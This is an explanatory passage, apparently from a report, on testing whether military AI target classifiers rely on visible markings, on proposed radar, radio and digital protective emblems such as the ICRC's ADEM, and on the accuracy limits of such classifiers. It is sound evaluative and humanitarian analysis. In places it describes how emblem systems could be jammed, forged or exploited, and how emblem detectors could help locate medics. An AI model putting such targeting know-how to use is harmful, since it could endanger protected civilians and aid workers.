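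A more serious problem is that the two-way classifier in the example above could easily pass the proposed test, because it spares vehicles with a red cross and the test would include no ambulances without one. Testers would need to add ambulances with covered emblems and check that the system does not treat the missing cross as evidence for an attack.

Many aid groups use their own logos instead of a protective emblem, as World Central Kitchen did in Gaza. Just Security notes that software can mistake aid workers for military personnel because they travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, and store supplies in guarded compounds. The commander's local check is partly meant to deal with this. Developers could train a detector on local logos, but the list would keep changing, and an enemy would face less legal risk for copying a charity's logo than for copying a red cross. It may therefore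 be better for a detected logo to prompt a pause and a call to the charity than to block the attack automatically.

### An emblem for several sensors

A painted emblem works only if a weapon's sensors can see it, so Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could also detect by radar, radio and heat. They describe a design but did not build or test it.

Their estimates show why they want several signals. A weapon might read a painted sign from about 100 metres, a radio tag from a few metres to several kilometres, and a radar signal from as far as 100 kilometres. For a fixed site such as a hospital, the signals would work together:

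1. A radar beacon at the hospital continuously transmits its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon finds its own position by satellite, then asks a database whether a protected site is at the beacon's location and whether the code is genuine.
3. The weapon sends a radio request to a tag at the hospital.
4. The tag replies, and the weapon abandons the attack and steers away.

The weapon turns away only if every step succeeds, so an enemy who jams the beacon or the database link can remove the protection. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person, but a fully autonomous missile may have no human operator. Under the asymmetric rule, the beacon alone should be enough to stop or delay the attack, but then anyone able to copy its signal could do the same. Designers have to accept one of these weaknesses, and the choice probably depends on whether jamming or forgery is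 more common in a particular war.

Cost is another obstacle. Hospitals would need transmitters, and armies would have to retrofit or retire older weapons. Hinck and colleagues doubt that every manufacturer and government would cooperate.

They also suggest a cheaper sign for field hospitals. Some cruise missiles navigate by measuring the height of the ground with radar and comparing it with a stored map. If medics arranged their tents or containers in a large cross of fixed dimensions, such a missile might recognise the shape and turn away. The cross needs no transmitter, but medics would need enough flat ground and time to build it.

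Ambulances and medics on foot move around, so a database of positions cannot cover them. Hinck and colleagues consider tagging weapons instead. Every rifle and other portable weapon would carry a radio tag, and an attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would cover the many protected people who carry no emblem, such as farmers and refugees, and if a signal were missing, the system would spare the person. But a fighter could remove the tag. A wounded soldier lying beside a rifle or a medic with a pistol for self-defence would still look like a target. Armies also seem unlikely to fit their own weapons with transmitters that help the enemy find them.

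The remaining option is for the weapon to recognise from a person's physical condition that they are protected. Hinck and colleagues would train a model on posture, injuries and body temperature, using ordinary and thermal cameras, with training pictures from combat videos, films and video games. As their examples show, this would be hard, because a soldier lying in ambush can look much like a wounded one, and an enemy who worked out which postures the model classifies as protected could teach them to its troops. Even so, emblems cannot identify the newly wounded, because a soldier who has just been shot has no time to put one on.

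Hinck and colleagues would prevent forgery by adding digital certificates like those web browsers use to check a site's identity. An authority could revoke a certificate after misuse, which it cannot do with a painted emblem. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a simple radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate. Devitt and colleagues prefer a blockchain, a shared record that no single body controls. Hinck and colleagues think a central neutral authority would be more practical and suggest the ICRC.

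### The ICRC's digital emblem

The ICRC has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem for computer systems, but it does not want to issue the emblem or approve each use. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC on law and technology, write that no international body should do either. Each country's competent authorities decide when and where their medical services display the painted emblem, and the ICRC wants to keep that arrangement for the digital one.

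The digital emblem would mark servers and networks, such as those holding a hospital's patient records, so that hackers working for an army know to leave them alone. It would not mark vehicles or people, but it matters for target classifiers because it is the most developed attempt to make an emblem that a machine can authenticate. The ICRC compared several designs and chose the Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

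ADEM uses digital signatures, which a signer creates with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The organisation that runs the protected system, such as a hospital, signs the emblem, and a separate authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement. In *ADEM Core Specification*, Linker (2026) explains that the endorsement links the hospital's public key to its identity and confirms that the hospital can "generally issue claims of protection". The hospital can publish the emblem and the endorsement in the public records that computers use to look up its domain name.

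Someone who finds the emblem would check that the signatures are genuine, that the emblem names this system, and that a trusted authority signed an endorsement. They would also need to know whether a key had expired or been compromised. States decide for themselves whom to endorse, according to Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem*. A hospital would benefit from collecting several endorsements, because an enemy might dismiss one from the hospital's own government but accept one from a neutral state.

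A valid signature proves that someone with the hospital's key issued the emblem for this system, and that the authority recognised the hospital as a body that may issue such emblems. It does not prove what the system is doing now. If an army moves its targeting data onto the hospital's server on Tuesday, an emblem signed on Monday will still pass the check on Wednesday. Frequent renewal would catch the change sooner only if someone inspected the server before each signature. Similarly, a signed emblem on an ambulance would be much harder to forge than a painted cross, but it would not show whether the ambulance was carrying ammunition.

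An attacker must also be able to check the emblem without the hospital noticing. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, a draft list of requirements for internet standards, explain that a military network could otherwise display an emblem just to learn when hackers were approaching. The hospital system that Hinck and colleagues propose would reveal the check, because the missile sends a request and waits for a reply. They consider this warning an advantage, since it could come up to 30 seconds before impact and let people evacuate, but an air force might see it as a reason not to install the equipment. If the check were secret, however, the hospital could not prove afterwards that the attacker had seen its emblem.

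Adapting ADEM for weapons would take more than a new transmitter. Under the current standards plan, each emblem must identify its asset by a domain name, and a drone that detects a truck cannot determine which name belongs to it. Fainchtein and colleagues mention a possible extension in which a short-range radio chip marks whatever it is attached to, but someone could move the chip to another truck. The check is also too slow for weapons. In an earlier draft, the ADEM Working Group told checkers to wait at least 300 seconds before classing a system as unprotected. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 kilometres in that time.

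### Progress in 2026

On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). Several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, and the Lieber Institute reports an earlier trial at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre. The next phase of testing and refinement will take several years. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost, and some organisations may lack the money or staff to use it.

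Technical standards are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's main standards, began work on digital emblems in July 2025. A year later, the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page listed only one document adopted by the working group, the requirements draft, and ADEM was still an individual proposal. States would also have to write the emblem into the law of war, either by amending the technical annex to Additional Protocol I or by the slower route of negotiating a new protocol. In November, organisers of the World Internet Conference in China selected the project as one of their outstanding cases, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). The selection is a sign of political interest but does not commit any army to respect the emblem.

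### Forces that attack medics on purpose

An emblem can also help an enemy find the people it marks as protected. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations that found that Russia and Syria had deliberately attacked medical facilities. SecurityWeek reports that early critics of the digital emblem feared it would give attackers a list of "soft targets".

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that "the opposite proved true". That history is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about a war in which one side is already seeking out hospitals to attack. In such a war, medical services need to be able to switch an emblem off. Some uses of the digital emblem would also require that, once it is removed, nobody could tell a system had ever displayed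 it.

The danger is greatest for radar beacons, which an enemy could detect from far beyond visual range. Hinck and colleagues therefore advise mobile units to use short-range transmitters or painted emblems. A camera-based emblem detector does not make medics more visible, since it detects only the markings they already display, but a force that wanted to kill medics could use it to search for them.

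## Tests that reveal dependence on markings

Testers cannot tell whether a classifier depends on markings if the markings and labels in the test set almost always agree. They have to hide the marking, change it, or collect real cases in which it suggests the wrong label. The labels also have to come from a source other than the markings, such as unit records.

### Hiding the marking or everything else

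In the simplest test, testers run the classifier on each original image and two altered copies, one with the marking covered by a patch and one with everything except the marking blanked out. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of the originals, 60% of the copies with a painted letter covered, and 90% of the copies that show only the letter. It is then nearly as accurate with the letter alone as with the full image, and much less accurate with the rest of the vehicle alone.

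Testers can also train a new network on each kind of copy, as Shaya did with radar images. The result may overstate how much the fielded model uses the markings, so this test is most useful before developers train that model. If a network trained only on cut-out letters gets 96% of the labels right, developers know the shortcut is available and can look for more pictures of unmarked vehicles.

If testers cover part of the door only on vehicles that have a letter there, the patch itself reveals which vehicles had one, so they should cover the same area on the other vehicles too. To avoid another clue, Shaya set each image's contrast from the visible pixels alone, so that the blank area would not change the brightness of the rest. Covering a bare part of the hull is another useful control. If accuracy falls by 35 points when the letter is covered and by 5 when bare metal is covered, roughly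 30 points of the drop are due to the letter.

The size of the patch also affects accuracy. When Shaya narrowed the visible border of the radar images from 16 pixels to 8, a small network's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 39.9%. Testers should try several sizes, because a patch that is too small leaves part of the letter visible and one that is too large hides some of the hull.

Showing a classifier one part of an image at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of parts. In all eight radar networks that Li and colleagues examined, the vehicle and the surrounding ground together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a classifier might respond to a painted letter only when the letter is on a truck. It would then do badly on pictures of the letter alone, even if it relied on the letter in every real image.

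### Marking-swap tests

A marking-swap test runs the classifier on pairs of images that differ only in the marking. Testers might replace one army's letter with another's, add an armband to a sleeve, or paint over a logo. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the two images different outputs.

Suppose the output changes in 60 of 400 pairs. The flip rate is 60/400, or 15%, and its margin of error at 95% confidence is:

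1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The true flip rate for such pairs is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. This range assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers made all 400 from pictures of 40 trucks, and every picture of the same truck gave the same result, they would have only 40 independent observations and a margin of error of about 11 points.

The flip rate also does not count score changes that stay on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and a new letter lowers a truck's score from 0.97 to 0.72, the output stays the same, but a little mud or haze might then change it. Testers should record the scores as well as the outputs.

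The result of a swap test can depend heavily on which marking is used. In the ImageNet watermark experiment described earlier, accuracy fell by about 27 points with the Chinese characters that the experimenters chose, but by only 3 to 12 points with other text. A swap test that used only one letter in one typeface could greatly underestimate how much a classifier depends on painted letters.

### Writing down the right answer first

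A flip can be correct, since a red cross on an ambulance should change the answer. The table gives examples for software that sorts vehicles into "target", "hold" and "unclear".

| Difference between the two images | Required response |
|---|---|
| Army's letter added to a civilian truck | Must not become "target" |
| Army's letter painted over on a tank | Stays "target", or becomes "unclear" if nothing else shows whose tank it is |
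| Red cross uncovered on an ambulance | Becomes "hold" |
| Red cross covered on an ambulance | May become "unclear", but never "target" |
| Red cross added to a tank | Becomes "hold" while a person checks, although the tank is a lawful target |

The fourth row follows from the rule that a missing emblem must not count as evidence for an attack.

Suppose the output should stay the same in 300 of the 400 pairs and change in the other 100. If all 60 flips are among those 100, the software has made 40 mistakes, by failing to change its output in the rest. If all 60 are among the 300, it has made 160 mistakes, 60 by changing its output when it shouldn't have and 100 by failing to change it. The flip rate is 15% in both cases, so testers also need to report in how many pairs the software responded incorrectly.

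Testers must write down the lawful response to each pair before the test, preferably with a military lawyer. If they waited until after the test, they could too easily excuse a flip by deciding that a civilian truck with a painted letter did look suspicious. If lawyers cannot agree on a pair, testers can leave it out of the pass mark and report it separately.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it when testers do not know the correct output for an image but know how a particular change to the image should affect the output. The guidebook describes two versions, one in which the output should change in a known way and one in which it should stay the same.

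### Accuracy in the worst group

Testers can also use unedited images and calculate accuracy separately for each combination of status and marking. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the model that used only the painted sign scored 96.5% overall but got every vehicle in the two rare groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy was zero. In the Pentagon guidebook's more extreme example of a misleading average, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless, because it would never predict an attack.

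Ten vehicles are too few to measure a group's accuracy well. To measure an accuracy of around 90% to within 5 points, testers need about 140 images in each group. Small groups can also make a good model look bad. If testers use 20 groups of 50 images and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, the lowest result will typically be about 82% by chance.

This test uses real pictures, so it avoids the problems of editing, but it can't establish the cause of a low score. A classifier may do badly on unmarked trucks because of poor light, for example, if most of them were filmed at dusk. The test also covers only the combinations that someone has labeled. In the UrbanCars experiments, testers who labeled only the background would have averaged the hardest images, those with two misleading clues, with easier ones.

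### Trials on a new front or in a new season

For a field trial, testers hold back all the images from one front, season or enemy unit until training is complete. Holding back random frames would repeat the ATRNet-STAR problem of near-identical pictures in both the training and test sets.

Testing the classifier on images collected under different conditions is the most realistic test, since weather, terrain, paint and tactics change together, as they do in war. But if accuracy falls from 95% in summer to 70% in winter, the cause could be snow, new paint or a fogged lens. Swapping the markings in the winter images would help narrow down the cause. If the share of predictions that change after a swap has risen from 3% in summer to 25% in winter, the classifier probably relies more on markings when snow hides the hull.

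After deployment, an army can monitor for drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. The Pentagon guidebook describes methods that compare recent images with the data used to build and test the model. These methods would detect the first snow or an unfamiliar paint scheme. They would be less likely to detect an enemy who started using a common civilian colour, because the new images would resemble images labelled civilian in the original data.

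### Tracing an answer to part of the image

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image, or each feature inside a network, contributed to an answer. They are useful when testers do not know which marking to swap. The Pentagon guidebook describes several:

- A saliency map estimates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the greatest effect.
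- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of an image with different parts removed or altered, then fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores.
- The Shapley value divides the credit among regions, as in the earlier radar example.

These methods can disagree. Suppose a truck has the same letter on its door and its roof, and a classifier outputs "military" if it detects either one. Covering either letter alone doesn't change the output, so a method that hides one region at a time gives both letters a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each letter half the credit, ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, because it includes the case in which the other letter is hidden.

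The result also depends on what replaces a hidden region. Li and colleagues filled hidden regions of their radar images with noise, partly because a black area would have resembled a shadow. The total credit divided among the regions still varied with the replacement, the vehicle and the network, so they compared each region's share of the total. In a photograph, covering a letter with a black patch could give the letter a different share than covering it with a patch that matches the green paint around it.

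If an attribution map highlights a red cross, the cross probably affected the classifier's answer, but the map does not show whether the classifier responded to the shape or only to the colour, or what it would do with a red crescent. Testers can check both by swapping the marking and running the classifier again, so attribution seems most useful for choosing which swaps to make.

Evidence from inside the network can be stronger. The earlier experiment, for example, switched off the components that respond to written words and observed how the answer changed. But this requires full access to the model, and the guidebook says the government sometimes cannot even query a model separately from the weapon or vehicle it is part of. Testers would then have to change the markings on real objects and observe the whole system.

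### How much a clean result proves

Testers need about 300 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate is below 1%, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of making no errors in that many trials. In general, *n* trials without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, so testers would need about 3,000 trials to show a rate below 0.1%. If they allow one error, they need about 473 trials to rule out a rate of 1%.

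An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 mistakes in 10,000 ambulance sightings. The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so three hundred trials in July sunshine are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform with a thermal camera in January.

Repeated testing makes a bad model more likely to pass. If an army tests 20 successive versions, each with a 1% error rate, and uses 300 new images for each test, the chance that at least one version passes without a mistake is about 63%.

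Editing an image can leave blurred edges, mismatched noise or a letter too bright for the shadow it is in, and the classifier may respond to these traces. Testers can reduce the difference between paired images by editing both, for example by cutting out the original letter and pasting it back in the unchanged version. They can also put removable panels on real vehicles and film them twice from the same flight path. The Pentagon guidebook suggests applying attribution methods separately to real and synthetic images and looking for differences in the features that matter most.

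### What official guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of American military systems that use AI, probably contains the most relevant binding rules. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers do not see. The set must include examples outside the range of the training data. Testers must be able to detect changes in the incoming data promptly, and live-fire testing must cover evasion and data poisoning. The manual defines evasion broadly enough to include repainting a truck to deceive a classifier.

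The manual does not require a marking-swap test, a test with the markings hidden, or results for the worst-performing group. It suggests checking whether combinations of features in the test data match those in the field. A determined tester could use this provision to ask for ambulances with covered emblems, but a programme could probably satisfy the manual without them. This supports Just Security's complaint that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for recognising humanitarian workers.

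The manual also excludes generative AI until testing methods mature, so it does not cover general-purpose models like those in the Vals AI test. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not specify how to test them either, since it sets no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The guidebook comes closer, explaining that people need assurance that a model makes its decisions "for the right reasons" and is not just succeeding by chance on a few test cases. But it is advice to test teams, and its explanation of metamorphic testing does not mention markings. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report from a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.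 The projects surveyed included target recognition and systems for seeing through camouflage.

Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires systems to follow principles that include reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm, according to a summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. Its second part is a toolkit for assessing ethical risks. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the British defence laboratory Dstl, states that the toolkit is not publicly available, so outsiders cannot check whether it calls for a control on markings.

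### A specimen test plan

The plan below is only for software on a surveillance drone that points out tracked armoured carriers to an operator, in daylight, in summer and on one front. Both armies use these carriers as troop transports and ambulances. The software reports the type of vehicle and any protective emblem it finds, and ranks the vehicles in the order the operator should examine them. It never labels a carrier a target, because the hull does not show what the carrier is used for.

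The figures are illustrative. Before the test, the testers freeze the software version, write down the required response to each pair and have a military lawyer approve the list. They use only pictures in which an emblem is, or would be, at least 17 pixels wide, the width of a one-metre cross at 100 metres in the earlier example.

| Test | Sample | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Painted letter added, removed or replaced | 400 pairs, 100 of them filmed with removable panels | Vehicle type changes in no more than 6 pairs |
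| Emblem visible, on ambulances and troop transports | 300 recordings | Software reports the emblem every time |
| Emblem covered on an ambulance | 300 pairs | The ambulance never moves up the operator's list |
| Tractors, diggers and other civilian vehicles, half with an army's letter | 300 recordings | Software reports no more than 8 as armoured carriers |
| Every combination of vehicle use and marking | 150 images per combination | Vehicle type is correct in at least 90% of images in each |

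If the trials are independent, passing the first test rules out a flip rate above 3% with 95% confidence. The two tests that allow no mistakes rule out error rates above about 1%, and the test on civilian vehicles rules out a rate above 5%. An army with only 30 ambulances would have to film each one in ten settings, which would give less certainty than filming 300 different ambulances.

The testers also add a neutral patch, such as a plain green square, to 400 pictures. If the predicted vehicle type changes in more than 6 of them, the editing itself is affecting the results, and the testers repeat the swap tests with panels on real vehicles. The developers use attribution methods to investigate failures, and the plan sets no pass mark for them.

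A pass covers only this version of the software, on this front, in summer. Before using the software in winter or somewhere else, the army repeats the tests with local recordings. If the software fails, the developers may retrain it, but the testers then need new images. If they reused the old images, the developers could correct the software's answers to them without changing what it relies on.

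## Whether any test can show that a model tracks status

The specimen plan does not require the software to report a vehicle's status, because the hull does not reveal it. This limits every other test too. A classifier gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, whenever it receives the same data. If two scenes produce the same data but differ in status, no classifier can be reliably right about both. A larger network or more training pictures would not help, because the data do not contain the difference in status.

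### The ceiling on accuracy

The best that any classifier can do with an input *x* is to choose the status that is most likely given *x*. Averaging its chance of being right over all inputs gives the highest accuracy possible:

ceiling = Σ P(x) × max P(status | x)

Here P(x) is how often the input occurs, and the second term is the probability of its likeliest status.

Suppose an army collects 1,000 scenes of armoured carriers. In 800 of them, something visible shows the carrier's status. The other 200 look alike, but 120 show troop transports and 80 show ambulances with covered emblems. The highest accuracy a classifier can expect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, or 92%. To reach it, a classifier must label all 200 as targets, including the 80 ambulances. A classifier that labelled a random 40% of the 200 as protected would get about 32 of the ambulances right, but its accuracy would fall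 to 90.4%, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject it.

The ceiling also depends on where the army is. If the 200 similar scenes on another road show 40 troop transports and 160 ambulances, the ceiling rises to 96%, but reaching it requires answering "protected" for all 200. The classifier that was best on the first road would score 84% on this one.

No two photographs are identical down to the pixel, so a network can memorise accidental differences between them. Those differences will help with new pictures only if they are connected to status. This also makes the ceiling hard to measure. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, used disagreement between human labellers as a sign that a picture was inherently ambiguous. That works for blurred photographs of cats and dogs, but people might all mistake an ambulance with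 covered emblems for a troop carrier.

The argument is sound, but it does not show how often such scenes occur, and the figure of 200 is invented. On a front with very few ambulances, the true figure might be 2 in 1,000, and few commanders would worry about a ceiling of 99.9%.

### Labels that share the model's mistake

The visible evidence allows a score of at most 92% on the 1,000 scenes, so a classifier that scored 97% should worry its developers. Either the test pictures contain an accidental clue, such as the terrain, or the labels are wrong. If the annotators judged by appearance, they will have labelled all 200 similar scenes as targets. The classifier can then score 100%, and its 80 mistakes will not appear in the results.

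Intelligence reports can cause the same problem. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the example of Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine, whose account is disputed, Lavender learned the characteristics of "known" operatives and rated most residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The reported clues included changing phones every few months, moving house often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

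Somebody had to decide who counted as a known operative. If intelligence officers had listed people partly for changing phones often, the system would learn to look for frequent phone changes. Testing it on other names from the list would then seem to confirm that it worked. A man who changed phones often because he repaired them for a living could be wrongly listed and wrongly flagged by the model, and the test would count the match as a success.

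The reported human check was also weak. An operator confirmed only that the proposed target was male, since there were no known female operatives. If the training list contained only men, the system had probably already learned to pick men over women, so this check would catch few of its mistakes.

Even a small share of wrong labels makes a test score an uncertain measure of a model's accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong and the model's output matches 970 of the labels, for a score of 97%. If all 30 mismatches are on wrong labels, the model's true accuracy is 98%. If all 30 are on correct labels, the model has repeated all 50 wrong labels and its true accuracy is 92%.

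Better records would settle many labels but not all, because lawyers can disagree about a case even when they know all the facts. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses a civilian who sets up an autonomous cyber system to attack a defined military target. The usual approach groups this act with scientific research and weapons production, which do not remove a civilian's protection. The paper argues that this grouping misses the difference between building up a capability and configuring a particular operation. For such cases, a test can only measure agreement with one reading of the law.

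An army can label footage of its own vehicles without relying on appearance, because it knows which of its carriers are ambulances. It can also film soldiers it has told to surrender or keep fighting. But people acting out a surrender may do it more neatly than frightened people do, and nobody can stage a farmer's real intentions. This method therefore works much better for equipment and clear gestures than for direct participation in hostilities.

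### Declining to act

A selective classifier labels an input only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of inputs it labels.

In the example, a system that abstained on the 200 similar scenes would have 80% coverage and could be right about every scene it classified. It would let 120 troop transports go, or refer them to someone with better information. Abstaining answers the argument about identical scenes, because the system no longer has to be wrong about one of them. It also fits the law's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article defending the lawful use of autonomous weapons, points out that human soldiers facing people without uniforms must often hold fire until those people do something hostile.

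However, the system has to identify the 200 doubtful scenes. If it learned from correctly labelled examples of both vehicles, it should be about 60% confident in "target" for those scenes, and a 90% threshold will exclude them. If its training data contained hardly any ambulances with covered emblems, it could be 99% confident, and the threshold would exclude none of those scenes.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real selective classifiers fall short of an ideal one, which answers all the inputs it would get right before any it would get wrong. With 92% accuracy overall, the ideal classifier could answer 920 of the 1,000 scenes without a mistake. A real one can answer the 800 clear scenes correctly, but it has to take the next 120 from the 200 that look alike. It gets 72 of those right on average, for an accuracy of 872/920, or about 95%. Ranking the scenes differently would not close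 this five-point gap.

Other parts of the shortfall come from the model and can be reduced. Adjusting the confidence scores so that "90%" means right nine times in ten does not help much, because it barely changes how the scenes rank by confidence. In tests on everyday photographs in 100 categories, combining five separately trained networks helped more, because their disagreements revealed some of the doubtful pictures.

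Abstaining works worst when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital that was not in the training data. As the pictures became less like the training set, the models' confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right, and the models became "over-confidently wrong". An army might see the same failure just after the enemy repainted its vehicles, when it would most want the software to abstain.

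A selective classifier, which answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, can look better than it is. One that answers only for tanks in open fields might be 99.9% accurate and useless for everything else. Testers would need to report both its accuracy and its coverage, the share of cases it answers, for each kind of vehicle and person. A commander under pressure may also lower the threshold to get more targets, and the reported accuracy would then no longer apply.

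### Adding information

The ceiling applies to a particular set of data, so adding more information can raise it. For example, a video may show medics loading stretchers, and a hospital's records may list its vehicles. Extra information cannot lower the ceiling, since an ideal classifier could ignore it.

Suppose the army learns which of the 200 similar carriers have recently stopped at a hospital. Of the 70 that have, 65 are ambulances and 5 are troop transports. Of the other 130, 15 are ambulances and 115 are troop transports. An ideal classifier now gets 180 of the 200 right, which raises the ceiling on overall accuracy from 92% to 98%. The number of ambulances it labels as targets falls from 80 to 15.

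Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features from proxy features. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. A proxy feature only tends to accompany that fact. A uniform is a proxy because it is only evidence of membership of the armed forces, and stopping at a hospital is also a proxy. Several weak proxies can add up to strong evidence, but never to certainty. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows all ten proxies on a list is a lawful target 90% of the time, and a person who shows nine is a lawful target about 75% or 80% of the time.

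Requiring a match on every proxy misses some lawful targets. In another illustration, 99% of the people who match a profile completely are lawful targets, but only half of all lawful targets match it completely. An army that accepts partial matches will find more of its enemies but also attack more civilians.

Video can sometimes show the fact that decides the legal question, such as a person firing at troops. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that software can often recognise whether someone is armed and where the weapon is pointing. It also accepts that a lookout, a person directing mortar fire by phone and someone carrying supplies to a combat unit are hard to recognise, although all three may be taking a direct part in hostilities. In the ICRC's example of the stolen weapons, the two thefts differ only in the thief's purpose, which a camera cannot record.

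The attacks on hospitals that had reported their positions showed that outside records are useful only if they are correct and reach the person or program making the decision. Bystanders provide plenty of information, but Devitt and colleagues note that relief organisations tend to treat messages and social media posts as impossible to verify.

Adding information reduces the number of identical scenes, but it also changes what testers have to test. If the decision depends on a camera, a hospital's vehicle list and a radio link, a good result for the image classifier alone is weak evidence that the whole system works. Testers would also have to try the system with the list out of date and the link jammed.

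### When status is visible

For some objects, appearance nearly determines status. A main battle tank is a military objective by nature, and a combat aircraft or an incoming missile is hard to confuse with anything civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls distinction between such objects largely "a simple object recognition exercise". The argument about identical scenes matters little here. If 2 of every 1,000 tanks had a status that their appearance did not reveal, a classifier relying on appearance could still reach 99.8% accuracy.

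The exceptions depend on the sensor and the area. The article itself warns that a weapon made to find armoured vehicles may strike heavy construction machines. A tank's crew may also be surrendering, and a weapon that matches only the hull's shape would not detect a white flag on the turret.

The law on surrender gives the defenders some support. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess what the soldier intends. A tank crew that has decided to give up but has not shown it is not yet protected, so there is no hidden status for a classifier to miss. Aircraft can signal surrender by waggling their wings and ships by lowering their flags, and some existing autonomous systems can reportedly already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons.

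It makes a similar argument about the wounded, whom the law protects if the attacker should recognise that they are out of the fight. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an infantryman in a trench can hear screams and see a lost weapon, while a pilot flying fast overhead cannot.

This narrows the problem, but only for surrender and wounds. Civilians and ambulances keep their status whether or not the attacker can recognise them. Armies might also benefit from using poor sensors, since a drone with a blurred camera has less information and so less to recognise. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to a similar excuse, arguing that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then plead that it had no time to check. The same reasoning seems to apply to a force that chooses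 a worse camera when it could have used a better one.

### Human soldiers and appearance

Human soldiers have the same limit when they see the same image. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), researchers from the US Army, Tufts University and the engineering company Draper analysed results from 40 male soldiers who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a computer-generated soldier walked towards the checkpoint among civilians, and the participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern alone whether to shoot him or let him pass.

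The participants studied the friendly and enemy patterns for two minutes and passed a test on them. The experimenters then blended the two patterns in different proportions.

| Share of the correct pattern in the blend | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6% |
| 65% | 12.2% |
| 51% | 50% |

The soldiers did no better than chance with the most even blend. They also leaned towards "enemy", misjudging 31% of the friendly figures and 15% of the enemy ones. They let the figure reach the checkpoint without deciding in fewer than 1% of trials, even though they sometimes could not tell which side it was on.

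These error rates do not describe a battlefield, where soldiers usually have more evidence than a camouflage pattern and mistakes can kill. The experiment also tested whether participants could tell friend from enemy, and camouflage determined the correct answer by design. It shows that people guess when the visible evidence runs out and that their guesses can be biased, but not whether they would rely on a misleading uniform when they had other evidence.

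Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of civilian casualties that is closer to real decisions. In the cases of human error, people either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. The second mistake often came from connecting intelligence to the wrong person or place, or from reading hostile intent into what someone was doing, and seeing more clearly would not have prevented it.

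Comparing classifiers with soldiers is a fair response to anyone who demands perfection only from software. A classifier that made half as many mistakes as soldiers could save lives, even if it relied partly on uniforms. But the comparison has to put both in the same situation, and a soldier at a checkpoint can learn more than a single image shows by shouting an order, waiting or walking closer. Every copy of a classifier will also tend to make the same mistake about the same truck, while human mistakes vary from person to person.

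### Three claims an evaluation might support

Much of the disagreement about testing comes from treating a result as evidence for a broader claim than it can support. The claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not depend on a named marking | Swapping that marking rarely changes the output | It may depend on another marking, the terrain or the shape of the hull |
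| The model performs well under stated conditions | Low error rates in each group, with independent labels and reported coverage | The season, the enemy's paint or the mix of vehicles may change |
| The model tracks status in general | None, if some scenes look alike but differ in status | The model must be wrong about some of them or decline to answer |

A model that does well on a swap test for a named marking could still identify targets poorly. A classifier that labelled every vehicle a target would pass, because changing the marking would not change its output. The test result is therefore useful only alongside evidence of how well the model performs.

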